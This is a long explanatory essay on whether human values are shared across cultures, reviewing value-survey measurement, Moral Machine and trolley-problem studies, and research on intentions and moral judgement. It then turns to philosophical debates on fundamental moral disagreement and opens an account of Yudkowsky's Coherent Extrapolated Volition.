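where *η* is how important the value is to that person. The number *λ* is how much the answer rises when *η* rises by one unit, and *τ* is the expected answer when *η* is zero.

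Configural invariance means that the same questions belong to the same value everywhere. Metric invariance also requires each question to have the same *λ* everywhere, and scalar invariance requires the same *τ* as well. Metric invariance is enough to compare how strongly a value is related to other things, such as voting, but comparing averages requires scalar invariance.

Failures of invariance can make countries look either more different or more alike than they are. Suppose people in two countries care equally about conformity, but a dictatorship recently fell in one of them, so "obeying all the laws" sounds unpleasant there and people answer half a point lower than they otherwise would. The survey will show a half-point difference in conformity that does not exist. If people there really cared half a point more about conformity, the survey would show no difference.

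The problem affects data from the widely used European Social Survey, whose version of the portrait questionnaire has only 21 questions. Cieciuch and colleagues report that earlier tests could separate only seven values in these data and that those seven did not meet the scalar condition, so comparisons of national averages may not be meaningful. A 40-question version did better in Poland and Germany, where every value except stimulation passed.

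Longer questionnaires pass these tests more easily, because many researchers accept a value as comparable if just two of its questions work the same way in every country, and two are easier to find when there are more questions. The looser test that all 19 of Schwartz's later values passed instead assumes that differences in *λ* and *τ* between countries average zero and have a small variance, such as 0.01, so that about 95% of them are smaller than 0.2. Whether that is small enough depends on the size of the national differences a researcher wants to study.

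### Abstract words and approved answers

The wording of the questions may also inflate agreement. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) observe in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* that people readily agree that kindness and fairness are good in the abstract, but history and culture affect what they take these values to require. Two people may both give equality a 7 even though only one of them thinks it requires women to have an equal part in politics. This may be one reason countries differ more over sexuality than over general goals.

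Schwartz and Bardi checked whether their ranking depended on their choice of words by randomly splitting the questionnaire's items into two halves 20 times. The two halves ranked the ten values similarly, with a mean correlation of 0.84. This makes it unlikely that a few odd words produced the ranking, but it doesn't show whether abstract wording in general affects the answers, since both halves were equally abstract. In a better test, 200 Israeli students' average ratings on the original questionnaire and on a very different one correlated at 0.95. But these were students in one country, where people may share an understanding of what the words mean.

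Respondents may also give answers that make them look good. Schwartz and Bardi reply that people in Finland and Israel who tended more to present themselves favourably did not report values as more important. They add that people's ratings are related to their behaviour, including their choice of career, voting and treatment of the environment.

Neither reply rules out a bias that everyone shares. Suppose all respondents add two points to benevolence and subtract two from power because they know what a decent person is supposed to say. People who are especially eager to impress would give the same ratings as everyone else, so the test in Finland and Israel would not detect the bias. The ratings would also predict careers and votes just as well, because adding a constant to everyone's score does not affect a correlation. The bias would change only the ranking of values, moving benevolence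 up and power down in every country.

Schwartz and Bardi argue that the top-ranked values are the ones societies have most reason to praise, which makes such a bias easy to imagine. If so, some of the agreement may be about what a person ought to care about. People in most countries would still have that in common, but it would be weaker evidence about what they will give up when benevolence and power conflict.

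## Where shared values lead to different judgements

Suppose a doctor tells two sisters that their father is dying, and they have to decide whether to tell him. Both sincerely rank honesty and kindness among their highest values. They may still disagree about whether staying silent is dishonest. If they agree that it is, they may disagree about whether his peace of mind justifies it. They may also disagree about whether a diagnosis belongs to the patient or to the family. Surveys that find similar rankings of values in most countries would not detect these disagreements.

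### What counts as honouring a value

Psychologists call a concrete example of a value, such as recycling for protecting the environment, an instantiation. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) tested whether countries that agree on abstract values differ in the behaviour they associate with them. Their first study had 630 participants, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. For each of four Schwartz values, each participant described typical situations in which that value mattered. The study covered 23 values, with roughly 30 to 40 people per value in each country.

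Hanel and colleagues expected clear national differences but found few. Some of these differences reflected local conditions. For example, Brazilians associated electric fences with family security, and Indians mentioned caste in connection with equality. Only two examples differed by 50 percentage points or more. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians but 3% of Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin. For creativity, 57% of British participants but 6% of Indians mentioned art. Answers also varied widely within each country. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in the United Kingdom came up in at least half the responses for a value, and none did in India.

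People can recognize that a behaviour promotes a value even when it isn't the first example they think of. In a second study, 427 students in Brazil and 250 in the United Kingdom read descriptions of behaviour and chose which of six values each one promoted most. The researchers left out India because many of the Indian answers, written in English, had been hard to interpret. Brazilians reliably chose the expected value for 94 of 138 behaviours, and the British did so for 110 of 137. British students recognized saving water as a way to protect the environment, although few had thought of it unprompted.

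Large differences remained for five behaviours. When asked about "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of the British chose freedom. Schwartz's theory treats these as conflicting values.

Both studies could have missed disagreements. With about 35 people per value in each country, a difference of less than about 23 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Participants may also have left out examples they took for granted. The matching task was fairly easy because the researchers chose the five wrong answers at random. It also did not test whether people think a value requires a particular behaviour.

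Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Turks valued equality as much as people in other European countries did, but supported equality between men and women less. In most of the other countries, people who cared more about equality in general also supported gender equality more, but in Turkey the relation was slightly negative.

### Which lives a car should spare

People who agree on what each value requires may still disagree about what to do when they cannot satisfy every value. In the Moral Machine, an online game, players chose whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million players from 233 countries and territories.

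Each scenario varied several features at once, such as the victims' ages and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers estimated the effect of each feature as a difference between two probabilities, averaged over all the other features. For age, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. When a young group faces an old one, the player can spare only one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Players therefore spared the young roughly three times in four (probabilities of about 0.745 and 0.255).

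| Preference | Strength worldwide | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | among the three strongest | much weaker in the "Southern" cluster |
| More lives over fewer | among the three strongest | stronger in individualistic countries |
| Young over old | among the three strongest | weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, stronger in the "Southern" |
| High over low social status | weaker but clear | weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, stronger in the "Southern" |
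| Women over men | weaker but clear | strongest in the "Southern" cluster |
| Legal over illegal crossers | moderate | about the same in all clusters |
| Pedestrians over passengers | weak | about the same in all clusters |

The three clusters come from a statistical grouping of the 130 countries with at least 100 players. The "Western" cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster includes Latin America, France and some countries with French influence.

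These differences are mostly in the strength of the preferences. The researchers compared clusters by how far each was from the average country, measured in standard deviations. In an invented example, if the effect of age averaged 0.50 across countries with a standard deviation of 0.04, a country one standard deviation below average would still have an effect of 0.46. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves, dividing them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the preferences. For instance, both men and women tended to spare women, though women did so more.

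Even a strong preference can conflict with another principle that many people accept. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that driverless cars should put human life above animal life, which fits the players' choices, but also that they should be forbidden to distinguish between people by age. The commission and most of the players value human life, but most of the players would program the car to spare a child rather than a pensioner, which the commission's proposal would forbid.

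People chose to play the Moral Machine, so the players may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that players from countries culturally closer to the United States made choices closer to those of American players (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that the game measures real cultural differences. But as with flattering answers to values questionnaires, a bias that players everywhere share, such as young players favouring the young, could distort the averages without changing the correlation.

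The dilemmas are also unrealistic, because players knew for certain who the potential victims were and that they would die, whereas a real car would have to estimate both. The researchers simplified the dilemmas in this way to keep the experiment manageable. They also did not vary whether the victims were the player's relatives, though they had found in earlier work that this made little difference.

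A later survey in the United Kingdom and Japan, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, partly confirms the results. British respondents again supported saving the most lives. Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians, which is surprising because the Moral Machine's clusters hardly differed on this. Japan may differ from the rest of its cluster.

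### Sacrificing one person to save five

The same website presented three versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about killing one person to save several. In each, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a man can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because the one person's body stops it. In Footbridge, the man can push a large person off a bridge to block the boxcar.

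Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% approved of the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Approval followed this order in all 42 countries, but its level varied substantially. The United States had some of the highest approval in the West, while China and Japan had some of the lowest in the East.

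As with other universals, most individuals need not share this order. Suppose everyone who approves of the sacrifice in one version also approves of it in any version where approval is more common. Given the averages, 51% of people would then approve in all three versions and 19% in none. Only the remaining 30% would distinguish between the versions, but they would be enough to produce the same order in every country.

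People who approve less of the sacrifice may value the five lives just as much. Approval was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily find new friends and partners (the correlation for Switch was 0.67). Earlier research in Western countries found that people trust someone less if they endorse such sacrifices. Where friends are hard to replace, people may therefore avoid saying, or even thinking, that the sacrifice is right.

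Self-selection is a problem here too. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Other samples partly support the order of approval, with Switch first, then Loop, then Footbridge. In Many Labs 2, an earlier project in 19 countries, participants approved of Switch more than Loop in 17 countries, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11, and they approved of Loop significantly more than Footbridge in 16. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice in trolley problems among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so this acceptance is not limited to young men online. These findings don't show what people would do if they really faced such a choice, and researchers still dispute how well the dilemmas reflect life outside the experiment.

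### Who is owed a share

Two people may both value fairness but disagree about how much each person can claim. Economists study such claims with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

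In a study published in 2005, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran games of this kind in 15 small-scale societies. According to Awad and colleagues' summary, most people do not play purely selfishly, but expectations about what is fair differ between cultures. A proposal to keep most of the money may therefore seem reasonable in one place and insulting in another, even though people in both places care about fairness.

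Offers are an imperfect measure of what people think is fair, because a proposer may make a generous offer only to avoid rejection. Suppose a proposer has 100 coins and expects 40% of people to reject an offer of 20, but nobody to reject 50. Offering 20 would earn the proposer 0.6 × 80 = 48 coins on average, and offering 50 would earn 50, so even a selfish proposer would offer half. Rejections are better evidence of a sense of fairness, since the responder gives up money, though some responders may just be angry.

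People also disagree about whose claims count. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* covers five small-scale societies and two large ones. It reports substantial evidence that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. People may think distant victims are owed less, or they may only care less about them.

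Field researchers on Yasawa Island, Fiji, found that villagers considered it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people they knew in the village. The villagers could sincerely believe in respecting property and still disagree with a resort owner about whose property that covers.

Groups may also disagree about who owes compensation. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, describe Curtin and colleagues' survey of ethnographies. In 45 of the 71 societies with enough information (63%), people sometimes held a whole group responsible for what one member did. A man might owe compensation for a killing he had known nothing about. In 16 of 38 societies (42%), people had some rules, usually about homicide, that imposed the same penalty whether or not the harm was intentional.

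### Whether an accident excuses harm

Rules like these challenge the common assumption that people everywhere judge a deliberate wrong more harshly than an accident. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were traditional small-scale societies, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. Participants heard stories about theft, hitting someone, poisoning a well and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the act was an accident or the person had a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

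Overall, the odds of a judgement one step more severe on a five-point scale were five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. This would raise a 50% chance of the harsher judgement to 83%. The odds rose by a factor of 20 for theft, but only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect also varied widely between societies. Intentions mattered most in the two Western societies and had no significant overall effect on Yasawa or among the Himba.

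Some other excuses were accepted more widely. People in all ten societies judged hitting someone less harshly if it was done in self-defence, or was necessary to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society excused an attacker for sincerely believing that hitting a weak person would toughen him up. Barrett and colleagues therefore rejected the claim that intentions matter in much the same way everywhere, but found support for the weaker claim that people in every society take some reasons for action into account.

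In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that words such as "bad person" and "on purpose" may not mean the same thing in different cultures. The Yasawans had given every story similar, mild ratings, and he suggested that they might have thought it proper to keep pointing to the middle of the scale. Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation, but that the data were still valuable as a basis for later explanations.

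Sperber's suggestion does not explain why the Yasawans excused self-defence and necessity in the other set of stories. A later experiment by McNamara and colleagues also found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more severely than Fijians of Indian descent or North Americans did. But the ten-society study tested only 322 people, so about 16 people per society heard each story in its deliberate or motivated form. With samples this small, the absence of a significant effect in a society is weak evidence that intentions don't matter there.

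Five years later, Barrett and Saxe argued that most of the variation is between situations within each society, and that no known society ignores people's reasons in every kind of case. Astuti and Bloch's *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (2015) found that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose. Americans also tend to ignore intentions when they judge someone for breaking a speed limit.

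A judgement also depends on its purpose. Whether harm was intentional may not matter to a court that wants to compensate a victim and restore peace, but it matters more if the court wants to express outrage. Some apparent disagreements may come from different beliefs about danger. People who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a well, so they blame someone who poisons it by mistake.

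### What a list of shared values leaves open

Suppose everyone in a valley accepts two values, "help people in need" and "keep your promises". A famine begins after a farmer has promised to sell his spare grain to a merchant. The list does not settle whether need outweighs the promise, whether a loan counts as help, or whether people from the next valley have the same claim as neighbours. It therefore allows him to sell the grain to the merchant, or to break his promise and give or lend the grain, either to neighbours alone or to anyone who is hungry.

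The list would still rule out burning the grain for fun. Similarly, the studies give good reason to expect that a car that killed a child to save a cat would offend people in most countries.

A more specific list of values would leave fewer choices open, but fewer people would accept it. Some would reject it, for instance, if "equality" explicitly included equality between men and women. Giving each value its average weight would not remove the disagreement either. Across the 42 countries, an average of 51% of participants approved of pushing the large person off the footbridge. A rule that followed this average would permit the push, even though almost half the participants in a typical country rejected it.

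## Whether moral disagreement is fundamental

The two sisters deciding whether to tell their father that he is dying may disagree only about how he would react. One thinks the news would make him give up, and the other thinks he would use the time to settle his affairs. If a nurse who knew him well convinced both that he would cope, they might agree to tell him. If they still disagreed, the cause would probably be a difference in values, such as how much honesty matters compared with peace of mind. Better information can't remove such a difference, so any common description of human values has to allow for it.

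### A test for fundamental disagreement

A moral disagreement is fundamental if it would remain even if both sides agreed on all non-moral facts and reasoned without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls disagreements "radical" if they would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for.

Nobody can put real people in this position, so researchers look for disputes that have no other good explanation. In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Fitzpatrick (2014) lists the usual alternative explanations. People may be applying the same principle in different circumstances, or may lack information about the case. They may hold different religious beliefs, have something to gain from one answer, or cling to their opinions irrationally.

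It isn't always clear which facts are non-moral. Fitzpatrick's list of non-moral issues includes whether a foetus is a person. But two doctors who agree on every detail of embryology can disagree about that, and if by "person" they mean a being it is wrong to kill, their disagreement is already moral.

### The argument for a hidden common core

Many people suspect that humans share the same underlying values despite their moral disputes. They reason that most of these disputes come from different beliefs or circumstances and would end if those differences disappeared.

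The claim about beliefs has some support. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty, for example, often disagree about its effects. But some may have adopted those factual beliefs because of their moral views. Someone who already thinks executions are wrong may be quicker to accept a study that finds they don't deter murder.

Correcting the facts may not end the dispute either. Suppose Ines would support the death penalty if each execution prevented at least one murder, and Tom would support it only if each prevented at least ten. Ines believes an execution prevents three murders, and Tom believes it prevents none. If both learned that the true number was five, Ines would still support the penalty and Tom would still oppose it.

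If the true number were zero, Ines and Tom would both oppose the death penalty and their dispute would end, but their priorities would be just as different. The end of a dispute is therefore weak evidence of shared values. To find out whether they share values, one would have to ask what each would say if the number were one, five or twenty. A description of their values based only on their agreement about the actual case would fail if circumstances changed.

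### When the same act has different meanings

In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker made a more careful case for a common core. Ragsdale (2003) explains in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* that Duncker questioned whether people who value a practice differently are judging the same thing. Charging interest was a sin in biblical times, but most people now accept it. Duncker pointed out that people once borrowed mainly because they were in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting their misfortune. Under capitalism many borrowers use the money to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to receive part of it. Duncker concluded that the meaning of lending had changed, while the value people placed on each meaning had stayed the same.

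If Duncker's explanation is right, people should accept one kind of loan and condemn the other where both exist. Many people do see nothing wrong with a business loan but condemn lenders who charge desperate borrowers high rates.

Duncker's approach becomes circular, however, if every difference in valuation counts as proof of a difference in meaning. Suppose one spectator at a bullfight sees torture and another sees art. These descriptions already imply disapproval and approval. To show that the spectators share a principle, Duncker would need to describe in neutral terms what each believes about the bull, the risk or the purpose of the event.

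Ragsdale applied the idea to surveys of values. He asked people to explain the values they had ranked on a questionnaire by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose method Schwartz adapted. People who ranked equality first tended to understand it quite differently from those who ranked it last. They may therefore disagree less about any one ideal than their rankings suggest, but in that case "equality" is a poor entry on a list of shared values. Their interpretations may also result from their rankings, since someone who dislikes equality may choose an unattractive definition of it.

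### Shared problems and rival answers

In her essay "Non-Relative Virtues" (1988), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum looked for common ground in the problems everyone has to deal with, including danger and death, bodily appetites and the distribution of scarce goods. "Courage" can then mean dealing well with danger, whatever that requires. If a soldier thinks it requires holding his position and a pacifist thinks it requires refusing to fight, they are giving rival answers to the same question.

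Nussbaum's argument explains how people from distant cultures can debate courage at all, but it doesn't show that the soldier and the pacifist would agree once they knew all the facts. She recognized that a problem might have more than one acceptable answer, and that culture affects how people experience even something as basic as the fear of death. Her common core therefore resembles the recurring problems in the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which societies can also solve in different ways.

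Michele Moody-Adams, another philosopher, focused on how hard it is to prove that a disagreement is fundamental. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she used Duncker's point about meaning to argue that an outside observer can hardly be sure that two groups are judging the same act. Members of a society also argue among themselves, so a few informants may not speak for everyone.

These are good reasons to distrust confident reports of fundamental disagreement, but they are not evidence for a common core of values. If observers can't establish what an act means to the people who perform it, they also can't establish that two peoples fundamentally agree.

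### The Hopi and the captured birds

The best-known attempt to find a fundamental moral disagreement through fieldwork is Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi of the American Southwest, published in 1954. Brandt, a philosopher, thought that a moral judgement is justified for a person if it fits the attitudes that person would have when impartial, vividly aware of the relevant facts and in a normal state of mind. He wanted to know whether everyone would have the same attitudes under those conditions. He could not find out from existing ethnographies, as John Doris and Stephen Stich explain in *As a Matter of Fact* (2005), because ethnographies rarely showed how much of a moral difference came from differing beliefs about religion or the natural world.

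Brandt found that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt expected many white Americans to object, so he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. The Hopi did not think that animals were incapable of pain or that an afterlife would reward them for suffering. They seemed to regard animals as "closer to the human species than does the average white man". He concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that ethnography is too uncertain to allow much confidence.

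Brandt ruled out the most obvious factual explanations, so his case is stronger evidence of fundamental disagreement than a bare report of a strange custom. But adults who don't interfere with children's play may still think it unkind. The Hopi may also have known that birds feel pain without imagining it vividly, in which case they wouldn't meet Brandt's own condition. And white Americans accepted much animal suffering for food and sport, so the two groups may have differed mainly over which purposes excuse it.

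If the disagreement was fundamental, it was about how much a bird's suffering matters, and the Hopi may still have shared most other values with their neighbours. One fundamental moral disagreement would refute the claim that there are none, but it would not show how common they are.

### Honour in the American South

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied another possible case. They argued that white people in parts of the American South have a culture of honour, in which a man must be ready to answer an insult with violence. They traced it to settlers from herding regions such as Scotland, where a man's fearsome reputation deterred cattle thieves.

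Fitzpatrick describes surveys in which white southerners were more likely than white northerners to call violent retaliation for an insult "extremely justified" and to disapprove of men who did not retaliate. In a field study, employers considered invented job applicants with criminal records. One had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, and another had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while northern employers treated the two alike.

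Nisbett, Cohen and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments at the University of Michigan, published in 1996. A man working for them bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners. Among students who were not insulted, it rose by 42% in southerners and 39% in northerners. In another experiment, a large man walked towards each student in a narrow corridor, and insulted southerners came much closer to him before stepping aside.

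In 2008 Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that this disagreement would probably survive the test. Neither group seemed irrational, both agreed about what counts as an insult, and being quick to fight no longer serves southerners' economic interests. Doris and Plakias admitted other explanations were possible but considered the research a powerful counterexample to the view that people would agree under ideal conditions.

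The laboratory results are the weakest part of this case, because a rise in cortisol is not a moral judgement. A student may be furious at an insult and still believe that hitting anyone would be wrong. The surveys and the job applications bear more directly on moral judgement, but critics reply that southerners may simply be more willing to forgive violence, or may differ from northerners only in how permissible they think it is.

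Southerners may also expect a man's neighbours to despise him for ignoring an insult, in which case retaliation protects his standing in a way that it would not in the North. Each group could then be applying the same principle, that a man may defend his good name, in different circumstances. This doesn't explain why the students reacted so strongly in Michigan, where few people would have expected them to retaliate, though they may have brought the habit with them.

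### An innocent man and a mob

In an unpublished study that Fitzpatrick describes, Kaiping Peng, Doris and colleagues controlled the facts more closely by giving everyone the same story. The authorities in a town with a history of ethnic violence can't find a murderer, and unless they punish someone at once, a riot will kill many people. They frame an innocent man. American students of European descent tended to say this was wrong. Chinese students tended to say it was right, and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

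The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether a riot would cause pain, so disagreement about those facts probably doesn't explain their moral disagreement. But the students may still have disagreed about other facts, such as whether officials could keep such a secret or whether one false conviction would lead to others.

Fitzpatrick sees some agreement in the results. By blaming the townspeople, the Chinese students showed that they cared about what happened to the innocent man. Both groups apparently valued individual liberty and communal harmony but disagreed about how to trade them off.

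According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book *Moral Psychology*, the philosopher Mark Alfano thinks that most supposedly fundamental disagreements between cultures arise because cultures weight shared values differently or because people are ignorant of the facts. Information can resolve disagreements caused by ignorance, but two people who know all the relevant facts may still give liberty and harmony different weights. Their disagreement would then be fundamental, even though they shared all the same values.

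### How much reflection is enough

Fitzpatrick's main objection, which applies to all of these cases, is that the disagreements may come from insufficient reflection. Psychological research suggests that most moral judgements are quick intuitions which people acquire without much deliberation. In studies of "moral dumbfounding", for instance, people condemn consensual incest between siblings but can't state a principle that explains why. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, a method in which people revise their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, but few employers or students have done this.

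This weakens the evidence from surveys but also makes fundamental disagreement very hard to establish among ordinary people, because a critic can always say that they should have reflected more. Brian Leiter therefore looks to moral philosophers, who have spent their careers reflecting and still disagree. Others answer that even philosophers may not have reflected long enough or in the right way. Whether more reflection would lead people to agree is a further question.

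The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming in moral reasoning. Many regard emotion as a distorting influence, while others think it can help people notice what matters. Suppose one person's pity for a captured bird leads her to condemn the children's game. If pity is a distortion, correcting it might bring her closer to the Hopi view, but if a lack of pity is the shortcoming, correcting that would bring the Hopi closer to hers. Two researchers could therefore agree on all the evidence and still classify the dispute differently.

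### Many values within human limits

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, accepted that deep disagreement is permanent but thought it has limits. In the essays collected in *The Crooked Timber of Humanity* (1990), he argued that people can pursue many different ends, such as liberty, equality, mercy and glory, and still be fully rational. These ends conflict, and in his view some cannot be measured on a common scale. But he thought that people can understand one another's ends, given enough knowledge and imagination. A modern reader can understand why someone would live by the code of a Homeric warrior, even while finding it repellent. By contrast, Berlin once imagined a man who saw no difference between sticking pins into people and into tennis balls. We would struggle to understand him as a human being with different values.

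If a value falls within Berlin's horizon whenever others can understand its appeal, the horizon includes many values that most people reject. Historians can understand, for example, why people wanted to conquer their neighbours or sacrifice prisoners to a god.

David Wong set stricter limits in *Natural Moralities* (2006), which defends "pluralistic relativism", the view that several moralities are adequate but many are not. He held that morality serves to make cooperation possible and to help individuals lead worthwhile lives, so any adequate morality must suit human nature, for instance by requiring people to return good for good. It must also be justifiable to the people who live under it without relying on falsehoods. A caste system that kept labourers obedient by teaching them that they were born stupid would fail this condition, even though we can understand why their masters supported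 it.

Moralities that meet Wong's conditions may still have different priorities. One may be built around individual rights and another around relationships and community, which is roughly the difference Fitzpatrick sees in the story of the mob. The conditions would then not settle the disagreement between the American and the Chinese students. It is also unclear how many moralities the conditions exclude. Wong doubted that the concept of cooperation was precise enough to support Curry and colleagues' theory, and much the same doubt applies to his own requirement that morality make cooperation possible.

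### Meaning the same thing by "right"

Yudkowsky argued in the blog post *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (10 August 2008) that two people can disagree about what is right only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be mistaken about it. He imagined one machine that tries to make as many paper clips as possible and another that tries to make pencils. The machines may compete for materials, but neither is mistaken about anything, so they don't disagree.

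Yudkowsky thought that humans are usually in a different position. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. For Yudkowsky, Bob's morality resembles a short computer program whose output Bob has not fully worked out, so the opinions he would give if asked can be wrong about it. He may have false beliefs about what a foetus can feel or be confused about consciousness. A religious upbringing that he now rejects may still influence him. Without these errors, he might reach the same conclusion as Sally.

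The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this account leaves no room for real disagreement if Bob and Sally have different moralities. In reply, Yudkowsky accepted that they would then only believe they disagreed, but he thought it extreme to say this of another human being. Even a psychopath, he wrote, shares our moral frame of reference if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that made him care about others.

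But Bob and Sally would argue in the same way whether or not they had the same underlying morality, so taking their argument as evidence that they do assumes the agreement we were trying to establish. Yudkowsky's account explains what a shared morality would be and how people who had one could still hold opposite opinions. It gives no independent evidence that all humans have one, and the case of the psychopath depends on a guess about which pill he would choose.

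People may also be able to disagree without meaning the same thing by a word. The philosopher R. M. Hare described a missionary among cannibals whose word for "good" applies to bold men who collect many scalps, while the missionary applies "good" to the meek. Hare thought that they really disagree, and concluded that both use the word to commend. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, challenge the inference from real disagreement to shared meaning. In their view, speakers who mean different things by a word may be disputing how they ought to use it. The missionary and the cannibals could therefore be arguing about which qualities deserve the word "good".

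Other philosophers think moral disagreement is a clash of desires. On that view, Bob and Sally disagree if he wants abortion banned, she wants it legal, and nobody can satisfy them both. Even if this account of disagreement is wrong, a description of human values would have to record such a conflict if it remained after they had corrected all their mistakes of fact and reasoning.

### What each view leaves for a common description

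| View | What people share | Common description |
|---|---|---|
| Duncker | The same valuation of acts that have the same meaning | A list of principles, each tied to a kind of situation |
| Nussbaum | The problems that every human life involves | A list of problems, with some answers left open |
| Brandt, Doris and Plakias | Perhaps a great deal, but not every basic attitude | A distribution, possibly with several peaks |
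| Berlin | The ability to understand one another's ends | A broad list of values without a single ranking |
| Wong | Conditions that any adequate morality must meet | A list of conditions, with several moralities that meet them |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | One underlying morality, if he is right | A single model whose conclusions nobody yet knows |

Fundamental disagreement doesn't rule out a model with shared components and individual weights. If the American and Chinese students differ only in how they weigh liberty and harmony, such a model can describe both groups exactly. The Hopi case is harder to describe this way. The model could include the suffering of birds as a component and give it a weight near zero for some people. But if most people gave most components no weight, calling them shared would be misleading.

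### Disagreement and objectivity

Much of this debate is about whether morality is objective. Philosophers who deny that there are objective moral facts often cite disagreement as evidence, so their opponents try to explain it away. Ragsdale separates three claims, all called relativism, that people often confuse. Descriptive relativism is the claim that some differences in values are fundamental. Metaethical relativism adds that there is no valid way to decide who is right. Normative relativism is the claim that people should follow their own group's values or tolerate those of others. Someone can accept the descriptive claim and reject the other two.

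Enoch's *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* defends the view that there are irreducible moral truths and argues that disagreement does not undermine it. Agreement does not prove that there are such truths either. Cofnas's *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020) argues that societies may be converging on liberal values because of self-interest and growing prosperity, which would lead people towards liberalism whether or not it was true. If half of humanity, fully informed, put liberty before harmony and the other half did the reverse, an accurate description of human values would have to include both priorities, even if one half were mistaken.

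## Whether values would converge on reflection

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. If a friend knows the diamond is in box B, handing Fred box A would not help him. A description of human values built from what people ask for today would contain many mistakes like Fred's, along with opinions that people would drop if they thought them over. It might be better to describe what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Whether a single description could then cover everyone depends on whether reflection would make people's wishes more alike or more different.

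The example of Fred comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 replacement for his earlier proposal, a superposition of everyone's preferences. Fred decides to take box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his "volition" is to have box B. Extrapolation means working out Fred's volition from what he is like and what is true. Yudkowsky wanted an extremely capable AI to do this for all living humans and act on the wishes they turned out to share.

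### The conditions of extrapolation

Yudkowsky asks what people would wish under four conditions:

- *If we knew more.* This corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the boxes.
- *If we thought faster.* This includes thinking better. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, the murder is not part of his volition.
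- *If we had grown up farther together.* People form their views in company, so the AI must also predict how they would influence one another.

These conditions seem to require a standard of wisdom from outside the person. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this by starting from each person's present judgement. A person can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then repeat the question from there. Asking what definition they would choose if they were wiser would not help, because that question already relies on a definition of wisdom.

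He uses three terms for what can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to their present self. At a short distance Fred would readily agree, at a medium distance he would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

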